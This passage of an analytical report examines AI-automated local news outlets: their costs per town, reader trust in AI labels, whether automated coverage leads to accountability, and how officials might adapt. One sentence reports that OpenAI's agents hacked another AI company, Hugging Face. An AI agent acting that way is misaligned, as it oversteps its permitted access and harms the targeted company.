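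Finally, an operator who buys everything from one company depends on that company's conduct and survival. Nota also sold its tools to newsrooms, and some of the stories its own sites copied came from those customers. *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the Globe stopped using Nota after the plagiarism came out. The Globe could still publish without Nota, but a Daily News editor relies on the platform for drafting, marketing and selling advertisements, and would have much more to replace. When Prism closed, thousands of articles disappeared from its website. A small outlet should at least keep its own copies of its articles, transcripts and subscriber list.

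### What one town would cost

Nota's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that a story cost less than $10 to produce. One of its editors earned $30 an hour, so $10 would pay for 20 minutes of his time. Paying him to listen to a three-hour council meeting would cost $90.

Suppose a town has a council that meets twice a month for three hours, a school board that meets twice a month for two and a half hours, and a planning board that meets once a month for two hours. That makes five meetings and 13 hours of recordings a month. The outlet also publishes 120 routine items a month, on topics such as events and road closures. The editor earns $30 an hour, and the town qualifies for Daily News's lowest fee, $299 a month.

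Routine items take five minutes each, about what Bay City News measured for the easiest ones. Checking a meeting report against the relevant parts of the recording takes an hour, and reading the documents attached to the agenda takes another hour. Complaints and corrections take 15 minutes a day. Following up each lead takes two eight-hour days.

| What the editor does | Hours a month | Monthly cost, including the fee | Subscribers needed at $10 a month |
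|---|---|---|---|
| Handles complaints only | 7.5 | $524 | 75 |
| Also checks routine items and the main claims in meeting reports | 22.5 | $974 | 165 |
| Also listens to every meeting in full and reads the attachments | 35.5 | $1,364 | 243 |
| Also follows up two leads | 67.5 | $2,324 | 435 |

These figures leave out insurance, lawyers, payroll taxes and fees for public records, so the real costs would be higher. The hours are guesses. A better model might reduce the time spent checking, but it wouldn't do much to shorten the two days of phone calls.

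The figures in the last column would be smaller if Daily News didn't take half of any revenue above its fee. To pay the editor $2,025 for the fullest version, the paper would need to bring in $4,349, and the platform would receive the other $2,324. An editor who could manage without the platform's marketing might do better with a transcription service and a subscription to a strong model.

Finding 435 subscribers in one small town would be hard. South Shore News, which uses AI to write stories about meetings in 19 communities near Boston, had 350 paying subscribers in June, according to a Boston Globe report that Kennedy cites in *Midcoast Villager*. That is about 18 per community. At $10 a month each, the subscribers in an average community would bring in $184 a month, less than the lowest Daily News fee. Advertising or a grant could fill the gap in some places.

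Even the fullest version would cost about $28,000 a year, much less than a full-time reporter, and most of that would pay for a person's time. If one lead in three became a story, as at the New York Times, the town would get about eight accountability stories a year. That would be a real improvement for many news deserts.

Cheap coverage might also discourage people from paying for that time. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, told Hutchins that a clearly labelled digest of meetings could be useful where there is little coverage, but that residents might think it already met their need for news. Daily News is recruiting editors in Aurora and Ouray, which already have newspapers. Allen has offered not to compete with local papers that pay for his platform. A co-owner of Ouray's paper said she couldn't see how a legitimate news outlet could accept that offer.

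### Whether readers trust it

In a 2025 survey of six countries, including the United States, Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher asked people how comfortable they were with news made in different ways. 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a journalist. The first three methods correspond fairly well to the unsupervised, single-editor and newsroom-tool arrangements, so readers seem to care a good deal about which one an outlet uses.

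To test how disclosing AI use affects trust in a news outlet, Toff and Simon showed 1,483 Americans AI-written articles, labelling them as AI-generated for only some readers. Readers who saw the label trusted the outlet less, though they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was smaller when the label came with a list of the article's sources, which an automated outlet could easily supply.

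Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. Labelling a headline "false" lowered its rating about three times as much. Participants assumed that AI had done everything without supervision, so a label that names the editor, like those at Tucson Daily Brief, may do less damage to trust in an outlet.

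An outlet that discloses its use of AI is therefore at a small disadvantage to a competitor that hides it. McClatchy's policy, which the Fort Worth Star-Telegram publishes, requires a clear notice at the beginning and end of a story when AI has substantially affected it. Bylines have varied in practice. Gizmodo, citing TheWrap, reports that AI versions of stories at the unionised Sacramento Bee named the editor but not the original author. It also reports that an executive told staff the company would use reporters' names unless their contracts let them refuse.

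None of these experiments took place in a town whose only news outlet was automated. People in such a town might trust the outlet more because they would have nothing to compare it with. The Gallup residents who shared the robbery story evidently believed it.

### Whether anything happens afterwards

Somebody has to notice a report before it can work through voters, prosecutors or officials' fear of exposure. Patch's AI newsletters had nearly a million subscribers in 14,000 communities by March (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), or about 70 per community on average. Seventy readers could be enough in a small town if one of them is the prosecutor, but officials may feel safe ignoring most issues of a newsletter that small.

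Officials do respond to automated outlets that make mistakes, as Gallup's police and tourism manager did. Examples of officials answering for something an automated outlet got right are harder to find. *Council members respond after local newspaper piece prompts townwide questions*, an AI-written summary published by Citizen Portal (2025), describes the more familiar case of officials responding to a newspaper. The paper, in Mitchell, South Dakota, had raised questions about a "good old boys" culture in the town. Residents texted, called and stopped council members to talk about it, and the members addressed the article at their next recorded discussion.

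An automated outlet can break news. RuntimeWire published a story about OpenAI's agents hacking another AI company, Hugging Face, three hours before Wired did. Its system posted the first version about six minutes after Merket gave it the transcript of a conference talk. But OpenAI had disclosed the hack in that talk, and Merket, not the system, noticed that it was news.

The best evidence that automated scrutiny can produce results comes from Brazil and predates modern language models. In 2016 a group of volunteers and programmers started Operação Serenata de Amor, a crowdfunded project to examine the expenses that members of the lower house of Congress claim back from the public. Their program, Rosie, searched official reimbursement data for meals that cost far more than usual, receipts from companies that had already closed, and purchases on the same day in towns too far apart for one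 person to visit.

Volunteers then reviewed the suspicious claims and in early 2017 sent the chamber about 600 complaints concerning more than 200 deputies. Some deputies repaid money, including one who had claimed for beer in Las Vegas. Rosie later posted suspicious claims on Twitter, with the deputy's name and a request for followers to help check them.

Rosie, an automated system, has led to small repayments, but apparently to no resignations or convictions. It also had advantages that a local outlet wouldn't. The chamber published expense claims in a standard format that identified each deputy, so Rosie was unlikely to flag the wrong person. The expense rules were the same for everyone, and people checked the claims before making formal complaints. A town's payment ledger might support a few similar tests, such as for duplicate invoices or several payments just below the limit for competitive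 bidding, but it wouldn't show that a company had paved fewer miles than it was paid for.

Brazil's federal auditors have a program called Alice that examines new government tenders and emails them about suspicious ones. They have suspended or cancelled tenders after such warnings. The warnings go straight to people who can stop the purchase, so they can work without a public audience. An American outlet might get more results by sending a well-documented lead to the state auditor than by publishing it to 70 subscribers. It would have to check the lead first, though, and auditors have backlogs too.

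### How officials might adapt

If officials know that software transcribes their meetings, they can say less in them. Most states require a majority of a public body to deliberate in public, but a chairman can phone the other members one at a time. Many states forbid this too, though it is hard to detect. A reporter might hear about the calls from an annoyed member, while a transcript would show only a quick, unanimous vote.

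In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that their meetings had been transcribed for years, and they agreed to publish the transcripts after a delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after this change and found that less experienced members came better prepared but engaged less in debate. A permanent record of town council meetings might have both effects.

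Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran arranged for an online newspaper in Vietnam to publish profiles of randomly chosen members of the National Assembly, with transcripts of what they had said. The profiles had little effect on average, but profiled members from the provinces with the most internet users became less critical in debates. Vietnam is a one-party state whose delegates have reasons to avoid attention that American councillors don't, so the study only suggests that coverage could make councillors less critical too.

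Officials can also influence coverage by supplying the text a model works from. A model that relies on transcripts and press releases will tend to repeat whatever they emphasise, so a mayor could read a favourable account of the budget into the record for it to summarise. The Colorado Crier, which opened in November, has emailed at least one state government entity to ask permission to republish its news releases, promising to remove anything immediately on request. The Crier also said that more than 1,500 town halls and other public institutions in Europe had already agreed.

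Some officials may bypass the outlet altogether. In 2024 the campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff removed more than 30 favourable "news" stories from its website and acknowledged that a consultant had created them with ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *Philly sheriff's campaign takes down bogus 'news' stories*. The Philadelphia Inquirer had exposed them by asking the local news outlets, which couldn't find the stories in their archives. That check wouldn't have been possible in a county with no outlets. The founder of South Shore News is also an elected member of the selectboard in Whitman, a town in the region it covers. A reporter in his position would normally have to stay away from stories about the board, although the conflict is public and doesn't mean his coverage is biased.

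Officials can also defend themselves by pointing to an outlet's past errors. Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government, authority gets blurred* (2026), a commentary for people who run public agencies, warns that AI summaries often sound official and complete while losing or distorting important information. That complaint is fair, but a chairman who has seen three bad summaries can also use it to dismiss a fourth that is accurate, and residents who remember the Walmart story may believe him.

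### Watching every meeting

One clear advantage of automated coverage is that software can transcribe every board meeting and read every attachment. The reporter it replaces could attend perhaps one meeting in three, and officials could guess which ones she would skip. If the chance of being watched makes officials behave better, monitoring every meeting might improve their behavior further.

Research in Indonesia supports part of this argument. Benjamin Olken studied about 600 villages that were building roads with public money. He told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, though officials adapted by giving more of the jobs to their relatives. Encouraging more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for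 the money made little difference on average.

The villages in the first group expected auditors with the power to report them. Olken measured the missing money separately by having engineers dig into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. An automated outlet that covers every meeting is more like the better-attended meetings than the audits, because it mostly records what officials choose to say.

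Regular publicity can still work if officials have something to lose. In Uganda, Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch had a local organisation score district councillors on how well they did their jobs, and told some councillors that voters would see the scores. Those councillors then performed better, but only where elections were competitive, whereas many American county commissioners run unopposed.

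The deterrent to an official is roughly the chance that someone looks at a decision, times the chance that they notice the problem, times the chance that they act on it. To use invented figures, suppose a reporter looks at half of a county's decisions, notices 40% of the bad ones among them and pursues half of those. A bad decision then has a 10% chance of getting the official responsible into trouble. An unsupervised site might look at every decision and notice 60% of the bad ones, but if anyone acts on only 2% of the problems it publishes, the chance is 1.2%. If an editor pursues a quarter of the problems the software notices, the chance rises to 15%, above the reporter's 10%. The example shows why an outlet would gain more from following up a few extra leads than from transcribing another board's meetings.

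The commissioners would also have to know that somebody was following up. An outlet could publish every question it sends to an official, with the date and any answer. A list of six unanswered questions about one paving contract would embarrass a chairman in an election year, as long as somebody had checked that he received them. De Leon asked the town of Oro Valley, near Tucson, whether Costco was coming, and the town confirmed that it was talking to the company. But when he let software at his video-game site decide whether to send such questions, two went to a game company's merchandise help desk.
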